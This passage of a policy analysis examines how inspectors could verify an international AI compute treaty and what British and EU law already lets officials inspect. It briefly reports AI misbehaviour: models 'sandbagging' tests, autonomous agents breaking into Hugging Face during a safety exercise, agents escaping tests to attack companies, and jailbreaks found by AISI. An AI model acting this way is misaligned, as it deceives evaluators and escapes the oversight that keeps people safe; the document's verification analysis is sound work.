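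Governments would have 120 days to find these groups of chips and register them, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until the inspectorate certified its destruction, so an owner could not hide working chips by reporting them as scrap.

The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. The government would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, compared with up to 108 hours after the team's arrival for an undeclared chemical site. While the inspectors waited, officials could search people leaving the building and their vehicles, which would close a gap in the chemical rules.

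Under the draft agreement, each challenge inspection would need the unanimous approval of an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, whereas stopping a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention takes a three-quarters majority. The United Kingdom would have no veto unless it joined the council. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both powers all the inspectorate's information and letting them use their own intelligence agencies to check each other. But if American spies found a secret Chinese data centre, American inspectors still couldn't enter it without China's agreement.

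### What inspectors would need at a site

The table shows what inspectors would probably need in order to check each claim. Some of the equipment does not exist yet.

| Claim | See or touch | Copy | Install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Server racks, serial numbers and a sample of chips | The chip register and purchase records | Seals and cameras |
| Location of chips | Declared buildings and chips in transit | Transfer and import records | Cameras or location-reporting devices |
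| Size of training runs | Chips, cables and power supplies | Activity logs, code, data and saved versions of the model | Network taps and power meters |
| Identity of a model | The computers running it | A digital fingerprint of the model | Secure testing software |
| No secret sites | Suspected buildings, at short notice | Sales and electricity records | Usually nothing |

### Counting chips

An inspector would check a chip by finding it in its rack, reading the serial number and running a test to confirm that it performs like a genuine one. A large data centre may have 100,000 chips, so the inspector would test only a random sample.

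Suppose the owner has replaced 1 per cent of the chips with fakes and is secretly using the real ones elsewhere. Each chip that the inspector picks has a 99 per cent chance of being genuine. The chance that every chip in a sample of *n* is genuine is therefore about 0.99 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5 per cent when *n* is 299:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If one per cent of the chips in a data centre were fake, 299 random checks would give the inspector about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The size of the data centre makes little difference. Even with only 1,000 chips, the inspector would need 258 checks for the same chance.

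If 1,000 H100s went missing from a large data centre, about one per cent of its chips, they could complete a banned training run in 12 days at the speed the draft treaty assumes. If the owner took only 100 chips, the run would take about four months, but the inspector would need nearly 3,000 checks to have the same chance of finding a fake.

The calculation assumes that the inspector can choose from every chip on the register, including those in rooms the owner considers sensitive. If managed access keeps the inspector out of one hall, the owner can put all the fakes there. The calculation also assumes that the test never mistakes a fake for a genuine chip. If the test missed half the fakes, the inspector would need 598 checks. The owner must also be unable to move genuine chips into the chosen slots, so the inspector should seal or film the racks before announcing the sample.

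A clean result would mean that an owner who had replaced 1 per cent of the chips would probably have been caught, not that there was a 95 per cent chance the owner was honest. The inspector would still know nothing about chips that were never on the register, or about what the genuine ones had been doing.

### Tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could start physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

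The chips might eventually report their own location. Servers in known places would send each chip a signal and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in London gets a reply within two milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 300 kilometres each way, so the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. This would avoid some visits and need not reveal the exact building. But each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could use another device near London to reply in the chip's place.

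Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for data centres. A few companies control most of the supply chain. According to Scher and colleagues' draft, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. But China is developing its own supply chain, which inspectors would also have to monitor.

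Britain doesn't make the most advanced AI chips, so British officials would mainly have to track imports. Serial numbers would be more useful than the trade figures they compare for chemicals, because officials could see which chips had not arrived.

### Checking how chips are used

A chip looks the same whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. An inspector would therefore have to account for how its computing time was used, much as a nuclear inspector accounts for uranium.

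A banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 hours on one H100, or 280 hours on 1,000 of them. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the owner can prove what the chips were doing for 90 per cent of that time, 72,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. That is about a quarter of what a banned run needs, so at that rate the owner could finish one in four months. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained hours across months.

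Inspectors would also need a way to check the owner's logs. One method is to repeat part of the training. The owner saves versions of the model at intervals, and the inspectors choose one and run the next stage themselves, using the declared code and data. They then compare the result with the owner's next saved version, allowing for small differences because the same calculation does not always give exactly the same answer on different computers.

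The owner may not trust the inspectors with the code, and the inspectors may not trust the owner's computers. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but admit that building one would be difficult. The draft treaty also forbids inspectors to remove data from a training site, which complicates this plan. A small group of trusted computers inside the building might satisfy both sides and keep the data on site.

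Baker and colleagues, in a working paper for the American research organisation RAND, describe six "layers" of verification. Each is meant to provide largely independent evidence, so a failure in one need not ruin the others. Three involve equipment:

- Security features in the chips themselves could record what they do. This could give inspectors the most detailed view, but a Chinese inspector would have to trust an American chip not to contain a hidden flaw, and owners might have to replace older chips.
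- Network taps could intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Technicians could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would need new hardware.
- Sensors could measure electricity use and other physical signs of activity. If a data centre used far more power than its declared work required, the inspectors would know that something was missing from the logs.

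The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could use these sooner, but it is hard to know how well they would work. Everyone who knows the secret might be loyal and not report it, and an employee might lie convincingly in an interview.

Baker and colleagues designed their system for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. It would cover the largest models, but the draft treaty requires monitoring at sites with as few as 17 H100s. Equipment that is practical in a huge data centre might be too expensive for a small site, such as a university basement.

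Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Chips that train a model together usually have to exchange large amounts of data constantly, whereas a chatbot can send its answers over a slow connection. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any of the company's code.

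This could help enforce a high limit on training, but it wouldn't enforce the draft treaty's limit, because a single group of 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months at the speed the draft assumes. Better methods of training over slow connections would make it even less effective. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that training spread over several sites will lose little efficiency.

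If nothing else works, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off while inspectors make sure they stay off. This would be easy to check, but the owner would lose the use of very expensive equipment.

### Making sure it is the right model

Suppose an agreement requires companies to test whether their models can help someone make a biological weapon. A company could pass by giving inspectors a weaker model than the one its customers use.

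Inspectors could calculate a short code, called a digital fingerprint, from the whole file of the model they tested. Any change to the file would almost certainly produce a different code. They could compare this fingerprint with that of the model in use. But they would have to calculate the second fingerprint on the computers that serve customers. Otherwise, the company could easily supply the right code from a different machine.

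Some AI chips have a secure area that runs only software both sides have approved. Inspectors could run their tests there without seeing the model or showing the company their questions. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions to be available soon, but warn that existing chips may not resist a well-equipped government.

Even if an inspector has the right model, the tests might miss something. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than it could, as an unsolved problem. An inspector who proves that a sealed drum contains the same chemical as yesterday may still not know everything the chemical can do, and that uncertainty is much greater with AI models.

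### Looking for secret data centres

A visit to a declared site can't show that there are no undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

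Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric kettles, so a government is unlikely to spot them on a satellite photograph. It would have to look through sales records, question technicians and encourage people to report what they know. The draft treaty would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might help if their own government is hiding the data centre.

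A determined government could also divide its chips among ordinary offices, for example by putting 15 H100s in each of 60 offices and connecting them over the internet. The draft forbids this, but an inspector who entered one office would find what looked like a legal group of chips. The network traffic might be the only sign of the other 59 offices.

Challenge inspections are the obvious remedy, but no state has ever requested one under the chemical treaty. The draft allows up to 20 a year in each country, and the United States and China would both have to agree to each one. They might agree to inspect a suspicious warehouse in a small country, but it seems much less likely that either would agree to an inspection on its own territory that could embarrass it.

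Scher and colleagues reply that a secret project also needs people. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview many of these people and notice if several disappeared from public life at once. That might reveal a project to build the world's most powerful model, but it would be less useful for detecting a smaller team repeating already published work.

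### How AI differs from chemicals and uranium

Chips are in some ways easier to inspect than weapons materials. An inspector can count them exactly, without the measurement errors that arise in accounting for nuclear material, and can identify a missing chip by its serial number.

Models are much harder to track, because someone can copy one without anything going missing. Once a company has published a model, nobody can collect all the copies. Scher and colleagues accept this, and their draft tries only to prevent large amounts of further training on old models. They argue that states should stop a dangerous model from being trained at all, because controlling every copy afterwards would require more intrusive checks.

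Preventing new training does not prevent harm from models that already exist. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Confirming the size of every training run would not have stopped them. An agreement meant to prevent such incidents would have to cover how companies run their models, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how well inspectors could monitor that.

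AI work can also move between countries more easily than a factory can. An engineer in Manchester can train a model on rented chips in Singapore, and an inspector who visits the Manchester office will find only a laptop. The draft proposes monitoring the chips wherever they are and holding every country responsible for its part of the work. This is reasonable if almost every country with large data centres joins, because companies could rent chips in any country that stayed out.

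The most serious difference is that AI training keeps getting more efficient. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and somebody could train it in a week on 16 H100s without telling anyone.

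The limit on undeclared chips would have to fall just as quickly. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of seven.

Supporters of compute limits reply that inspectors can at least measure compute before training begins, which they can't do with a model's abilities, and that the inspectorate could lower the limits as methods improve. Under the draft, the head of the inspectorate could make an urgent change immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

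The other response is to slow the improvements. The draft would restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, and inspectors would interview researchers to check that they were obeying. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but believe that chip limits would soon stop working without these restrictions.

I think the problem is real, but the ban on research into better training methods is the least convincing part of the scheme. It would be hard to enforce because a researcher can work out a better method on paper, while making nerve agent requires a laboratory. A duty to report research, like the British one for paper studies on nuclear technology, is much easier to enforce. Without an effective ban, compute limits would probably be useful for a few years and then need replacing.

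### What is possible now

The proposals differ on how soon inspections could work. Harack and colleagues say states could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues believe their draft would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately.

Much of the disagreement over what inspectors would have to check comes from different expectations of how much access governments will allow. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that inspectors will have to respect that secrecy. The draft treaty makes some allowances for sensitive sites but generally relies on giving inspectors continuous access and switching off chips they can't check. Scher and Thiergart explain that more physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

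Some of the technology may take years to develop. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years, then attach it to existing chips. For security features built into the chips, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years and say they know of no significant progress in the year after that estimate appeared.

An early agreement would probably be the most intrusive. A few OPCW inspectors might spend up to four days at a British chemical plant, but a large data centre might have foreign inspectors in the building every day until both sides trusted equipment to replace them.

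## What British law already lets officials inspect at AI companies and data centres

As of the start of December 2026, no British official has a legal right to enter a data centre to find out how much AI training is happening there. Some regulators can enter AI companies' buildings, and others may soon be able to, but for other purposes, such as checking cyber security or the handling of personal data. The government body that knows most about advanced AI has no powers of entry.

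### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Unlike the ONR, it is not a statutory regulator. It gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If a developer refuses access, AISI cannot serve a notice or ask for a warrant. It also has no legal right to check that the model it tested is the one the company later sells.

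Voluntary access has still produced useful results. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes two years of tests in fields including cyber security, chemistry and biology. AISI's staff also looked for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. They found one in minutes in one generation of models and in several hours in a later one, but every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. These tests examine what models can do and how well their safeguards work, not how many chips a company has or how much training it has done.

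In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. AISI published a letter that month saying Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* treats the announcement as the end of an American block, although ministers never confirmed a general loss of access.

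An Act giving AISI a right of access would solve only part of this problem. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, and a British court would struggle to make either hand over a model that the US government had told it to withhold. Britain could fine a company or restrict its sales in the country, but British users might then lose access to the model. Google DeepMind would be easier to compel because it is based in London, though its parent company is American.

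### Promises to host outside evaluators

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company could learn much more than one who tests a finished model over the internet.

A company's pledge to host evaluators is legally close to an invitation. It does not give the British government a right to send anyone, and a public promise made to nobody in particular is not normally a contract. The evaluators would probably sign contracts that they could enforce against the companies, but those contracts might also forbid them to report what they saw. If a company in Britain withdrew its permission, an evaluator who refused to leave would become a trespasser. A company that lied about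 hosting evaluators might break consumer or securities law, but the penalty would not give anyone access.

British law already has a compulsory version of this arrangement for online services. Under section 104 of the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can get a report from a "skilled person" on whether a service is complying with the Act. The company must pay for the report and help the expert prepare it. Ofcom has no such power over AI training.

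### No government bill on frontier AI

The previous Labour government promised comprehensive AI legislation but did not introduce it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress on the legislation under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, by September 2026. In a report that month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill. Governments usually reply to such reports within two months, but Burnham's government does not appear to have published a formal reply by early December.

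Ministers' statements since then have not settled the question. In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

A second committee, on business, innovation, science and trade, called in November for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could demand independent checks of companies' safety claims and pause high-risk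 training. The separation seems sensible, because companies may be less frank with AISI's scientists if the same organisation can shut down their work.

On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

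A private member's bill introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel goes much further. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines by an AI system's ability to cause serious damage to national security by overcoming or sidelining human authorities. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building such a system. These could include chips, so the bill comes closer than any government proposal to the checks an international agreement would need. Its second reading was due on 13 November, but private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

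### Cyber security law and data centres

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require important services to protect their computer systems. The Information Commissioner enforces them against cloud computing companies, which rent out processing power. An inspector can enter business premises at a reasonable time if this may be necessary or helpful for the inspection. The inspector can copy documents, examine equipment, take statements, and carry out tests or tell the company to do so. The inspector does not need to suspect a breach. The maximum penalty is £17 million.

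The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would extend these Regulations to data centres, but it is not yet law. The government introduced it in November 2025, and the King's Speech of May 2026 carried it over into a new session, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. MPs debated it again in late November 2026, after the Lords amended it. On 1 December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described it as upcoming. Even after royal assent, the rules for data centres would need to be brought into force.

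Ofcom would be the operational regulator for data centres. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the thresholds as 1 megawatt of computing equipment for a standalone data centre and 10 megawatts for one that serves only its owner. The Bill as introduced would raise the maximum penalty for the more serious breaches to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

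These thresholds are far too high for the draft treaty on superintelligence, which limits undeclared chips to 16 H100s. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so a company could run about 7,000 of them in its own data centre without reaching 10 megawatts. In about 40 hours, those chips could finish a training run big enough for the draft treaty to ban. Baroness Kidron proposed letting Ofcom bring smaller data centres under the rules, but only if an incident at one would be likely to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

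The inspectors would also be looking for different things. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* explains that the existing rules deal with threats such as hacking, power cuts and physical damage. A data centre could therefore pass an inspection of its locks, backup generators and access records while its chips were training a banned model.

In February 2026, a minister resisted AI amendments to the Bill by calling it "technology-agnostic", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. But by October the government had tabled its own AI clause, after AI agents escaped from tests and attacked real companies.

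Accounts differ on how far the new clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. The Bill could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

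Both accounts come from opinion pieces, and each author has a reason to stress one side. Smith fears that regulation will delay British access to new models, while Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, wants stricter rules. Much will depend on the detailed regulations, and Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the government will consult industry on them. Even on Smith's reading, the clause is about cyber security and would not create a general right to inspect AI training.

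The government has been more reluctant to take a power to switch AI off. In May, Sobel proposed an emergency power to shut down data centres, with the support of 11 MPs. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court. The government later resisted a similar amendment in the Lords, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

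### Ofcom's powers under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 contains the most useful model for inspecting software. It covers search engines, pornography sites, and social networks and other services where users share content. In its original form, it also covers some AI chatbots, such as those that search the web, but not those that only answer a single user from their own training.

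Under section 100, Ofcom can require any information it needs for its online safety work, without suspecting a breach. A company may have to generate information it doesn't already have. It may also have to let Ofcom view its systems remotely, including by watching a live demonstration of how an algorithm works or seeing the results of a test. For example, Ofcom could ask a social network to run a set of test posts through its moderation software while officials watched from their own office. Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice of a remote viewing.

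Under Schedule 12, people authorised by Ofcom can enter a provider's business premises without a warrant after giving seven days' notice. Ofcom can also serve an audit notice, which requires the company to admit Ofcom staff, show them documents and let them watch the service operating. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and cannot get in by other means, it can ask a magistrate for a warrant.

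A company that breaks its duties under the Act can face a penalty of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Individuals can go to prison for up to two years for the worst offences connected with information notices. One of these is giving Ofcom encrypted information to stop it from understanding the contents, an offence with no equivalent in the weapons Acts.

Ofcom can also make a company name a senior manager responsible for answering a notice. That manager commits an offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent certain breaches. Naming the manager in advance avoids a difficulty with the weapons Acts, which is proving afterwards which executive was in charge.

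### The Information Commissioner's assessment notices

The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law, though Parliament has passed legislation to replace the office with an Information Commission. Under section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the Commissioner can serve an assessment notice on an organisation that handles personal data, to check whether it is obeying the law. This power usually covers AI developers because their training data contains information about people.

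The notice can require the company to admit the Commissioner's staff, show them documents and equipment, explain both, and make employees available for interview. The staff can also watch the company process personal data on the premises. They might therefore watch part of a training run, but only to check whether the company was using the data lawfully.

A company normally has time to appeal to a tribunal before it has to comply. The Commissioner can shorten this to seven days in an urgent case, or less if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Ignoring a notice can lead to a penalty of £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the company refuses entry, the Commissioner can ask a judge for a warrant.

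The table compares the powers.

| Source of access | Who may enter or test | Trigger | What they may see or require | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements | AISI's staff | The company agrees | Whatever the company offers | None |
| 2018 cyber Regulations, for cloud companies | The Information Commissioner's inspectors | A check on security duties | Premises, documents, equipment, statements and tests | £17 million |
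| Cyber Bill, for data centres | Ofcom's inspectors, once in force | A check on security duties | Much the same | £17 million or 4% of turnover |
| Online Safety Act | People authorised by Ofcom | Ofcom's online safety work; a suspected breach for a warrant | Information, live demonstrations, tests, remote viewing and premises | £18 million or 10% of revenue; two years in prison for some offences |
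| Data Protection Act | The Commissioner's staff | A check on data protection duties | Premises, documents, equipment, interviews and data processing | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |

### How these powers compare with the weapons and nuclear Acts

OPCW and IAEA inspectors can already ask a site to run its equipment in a live demonstration, but they have to be there in person, whereas Ofcom can watch remotely. Remote viewing might suit an AI agreement well because a company may object less to inspectors seeing the result of a test than to them handling the model. The inspectors would still need some way to confirm that they were watching the real system.

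The newer penalties are also much larger. A company with annual revenue of £20 billion could face a penalty of £2 billion under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom can impose it without a criminal trial, although the company can appeal. Obstructing a chemical inspection, by contrast, leads to a fine only after a criminal conviction.

The weapons and nuclear Acts are stronger in other ways. The Acts of 1996 and 2000 protect equipment that inspectors leave behind, while none of the digital powers clearly lets an inspector install a monitoring device and return for the results. Seven days' notice would also be far too long when an inspector is looking for evidence that an employee could delete in seconds.

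The biggest gap is that none of these laws is connected with a treaty, and none gives an international inspector a right of entry. Ofcom could perhaps authorise a foreign expert to join its staff on a visit, but the expert would be working for Ofcom. If Ofcom entered a data centre to check a declaration under an AI treaty while claiming to test the site's cyber security, the owner would have a good case for judicial review under *Padfield*.

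Sending the findings abroad would be difficult too. Ofcom can share online safety information only with overseas regulators on a list made by ministers, and mainly to help them regulate online services. Telecompaper reports that the government wants to restrict international sharing under the cyber Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This restriction is reasonable for reports about weaknesses in a power station's computers, but an AI agreement that included China would require Britain to send findings to a body with Chinese members, and Parliament would have to expressly permit that.

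### The European Commission's powers over AI models

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to model inspection than anything in British law. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply its technical documents and any further information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's online interface or other technical means, including the source code.

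The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the abilities that create such risks. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. If a developer refuses information or access, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

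The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation under Article 92 or fined a developer. This is not very surprising after four months, since the Commission would normally ask for documents first. But it means nobody knows how well compulsory access to a model works, or how a developer would respond if the US government objected.

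The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it applies in member states without an Act of each national parliament, whereas an international inspector would need an Act of Parliament to have legal powers in Britain. Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission's officials obtain information and access models, but not enter data centres. The EU Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and research on a model before its release. A company that trained a powerful model and used it only internally might therefore argue that the Commission had no right to examine it.

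Critics worry that rules like these will make developers hold models back. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The EU's higher figure may partly reflect its stricter rules, but Britain had delays without any equivalent of the AI Act. Avoiding inspection powers would therefore not guarantee that Britain got new models on time.

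## Drafting an AI inspection Act from the weapons and nuclear statutes

The campaign group ControlAI drafted a bill that partly overlaps with an AI inspection Act, and Alex Sobel presented it to MPs in September 2026. Besides banning superintelligence, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would "establish monitoring and control powers". According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the drafting, and the group sees a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

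An inspection Act would have a narrower purpose. It would let international inspectors check whatever limits states had agreed, whether or not they included a ban on superintelligence. The scheme below is original, not a version of ControlAI's bill. It starts from the weapons and nuclear Acts and adds the powers that the published verification proposals would need.

### Which clauses to copy, change or invent

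Several of the clauses concern a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so the weights are usually among the most valuable things a developer owns.

| Treatment | Clause | Nearest existing provision | Version for an AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Named inspection team | 1996 Act, s. 25(2) | The same, plus a quick way to replace an inspector who falls ill |
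| Copy | Escort | 1996 Act, s. 25(4) | The same, with a computer engineer among the officials |
| Copy | Immunities | 1996 Act, s. 27; 1998 Act, s. 8 | The same, except that storage devices stay on site |
| Copy | Self-identification | 1996 Act, s. 23; 2000 Act, s. 3 | Owners of more than an agreed number of chips must come forward |
| Copy | Notices for information and records | 2000 Act, s. 2 | The same, for chip sellers, chip owners and developers |
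| Change | Specified area | 1996 Act, s. 25(2) | List racks and computer accounts as well as buildings |
| Change | Managed access | 2000 Act, s. 5(2) | Expressly protect weights and other customers' data |
| Change | Confidentiality | 2000 Act, s. 6 | Protect secrets after a firm closes, and punish leaks abroad |
| Change | Penalties | 1996 Act, s. 26 | Add prison for the worst obstruction |
| Change | Defence exclusion | 2019 Regulations | Hide the content of defence work but count the chips and hours |
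| Invent | Remote systems | 2000 Act, s. 8(2)(c), for criminal searches only | Let inspectors examine files that staff can open from the site |
| Invent | Tests on a model | None | Let inspectors run approved tests without seeing the weights |
| Invent | Preserving logs | 2000 Act, s. 2(7), in part | An automatic duty from the first day of a training run |
| Invent | Network monitors | 1996 Act, s. 26(1)(b), on interference | Rules on who owns, repairs and reads them |
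| Invent | Halting a training run | 1996 Act, s. 12, on equipment | Stop one job without closing the building |

An AI inspection Act would need to do more than reword the nuclear regulations' exclusion for defence work. The exclusion is manageable for uranium because an operator can keep it in a separate store, but the same AI chips can do military work and train a commercial model on the same day. The 1998 Act leaves a similar judgment to a minister. Its offence does not cover a nuclear weapon explosion in an armed conflict, and under section 1(3) the Secretary of State decides whether an explosion happened in one. If a minister could certify any AI job as defence work, the certificate could hide a banned training run.

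Scher and colleagues would give sensitive sites more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. An AI Act could follow them by keeping the content of defence jobs secret while counting the chips and the hours they are used. Some risk would remain, because the hours spent on secret jobs could add up to a banned training run over several months.

A company might also lease space for its servers on a military base. Parliament dealt with private occupiers of Crown land in section 4 of the 1991 Act on conventional forces, and an AI Act could use the same rule.

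Network monitors raise the question of who should own them. An instrument in a chemical plant may record what happens in one pipe, but a device on a data centre's network could read every customer's traffic, and someone must be available to repair it at any hour. The test-ban treaty's monitoring stations offer a precedent. The CTBTO guide explains that states own and operate the stations they host, under the authority of the treaty's secretariat. It also suggests laws to secure access to stations on private land.

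A British body could own the AI monitors on similar terms, while the inspectorate held the seals. Other states might distrust monitors owned by the country under inspection, so inspectors would need the right to take some of them apart. Permanent equipment should be familiar to owners, since data centres already have security cameras, as Baker and colleagues point out. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras in nuclear facilities, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote.

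### One inspection from declaration to report

Suppose a company owns a data centre near Leeds with 20,000 H100s. A British developer with an American parent company rents 4,000 of them for 60 days. A hospital and a bank keep their data in the same building. States have agreed to ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, with any further training of the same model counted towards the limit, and have set up an inspectorate. Parliament has passed an AI Act that copies the weapons and nuclear Acts almost word for word.

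Section 23 of the 1996 Act, on self-identification, works well for the owner, who can easily count chips. It works less well for the training run, because the owner knows how many hours a customer buys but not how the customer uses them. The developer declares a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the limit, which should take about 15 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. It says the chips will spend the other 45 days answering customers' questions, but that is long enough for one and a half runs at the limit.

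To learn more, officials serve a notice under section 2 of the 2000 Act. As enacted, the Act allows a notice to go to anyone, but section 10 treats a company's address as its registered or principal office in the United Kingdom. The American parent has no British office, so officials serve the subsidiary, which truthfully replies that the training code is in California.

A better rule would stop the owner from starting a large job until the customer had filed a full declaration. The owner would not have to read any code, and it already knows the size of the job because it bills the customer. Holding the owner responsible for a customer's lies would be unfair, so the owner should only have to check that a declaration exists.

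An earlier proposal from ControlAI would have gone further by requiring licences for training above 10²⁵ FLOP and for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 100 H100s. Licensing lets officials block training before it starts, but they must understand each application well enough to refuse it.

On day 35, a network monitor shows that the 4,000 chips have exchanged data for the past 20 days as they would in training. The inspectorate asks to visit, and the minister issues an authorisation under section 25 of the 1996 Act, naming three inspectors and giving the building as the specified area. That area should not include the hospital's servers, and it misses the developer's activity logs, which are kept on a computer in Ireland. Section 8 of the 2000 Act would cover logs that staff can open from the site, but only during a criminal search. An authorisation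 for an AI inspection should therefore list the racks and accounts that inspectors may examine and exclude the rest of the building.

At the gate, the escort shows the authorisation to the owner's security guard. Section 25(7) gives only the occupier a right to see it. The developer rents computing time and may not occupy any part of the building, so it may have no such right. The same is true of the hospital if it only rents storage. An AI Act should extend the right to anyone whose equipment or data is in the specified area.

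Section 26 is better suited to a shared building because it applies to any person who refuses the escort's request without a reasonable excuse. It covers both the guard in Leeds and the developer's engineer in London. The CTBTO's model Act adds a useful duty to give whatever internal instructions are necessary to provide access. Without it, the guard might be willing to help but have no key to the developer's racks.

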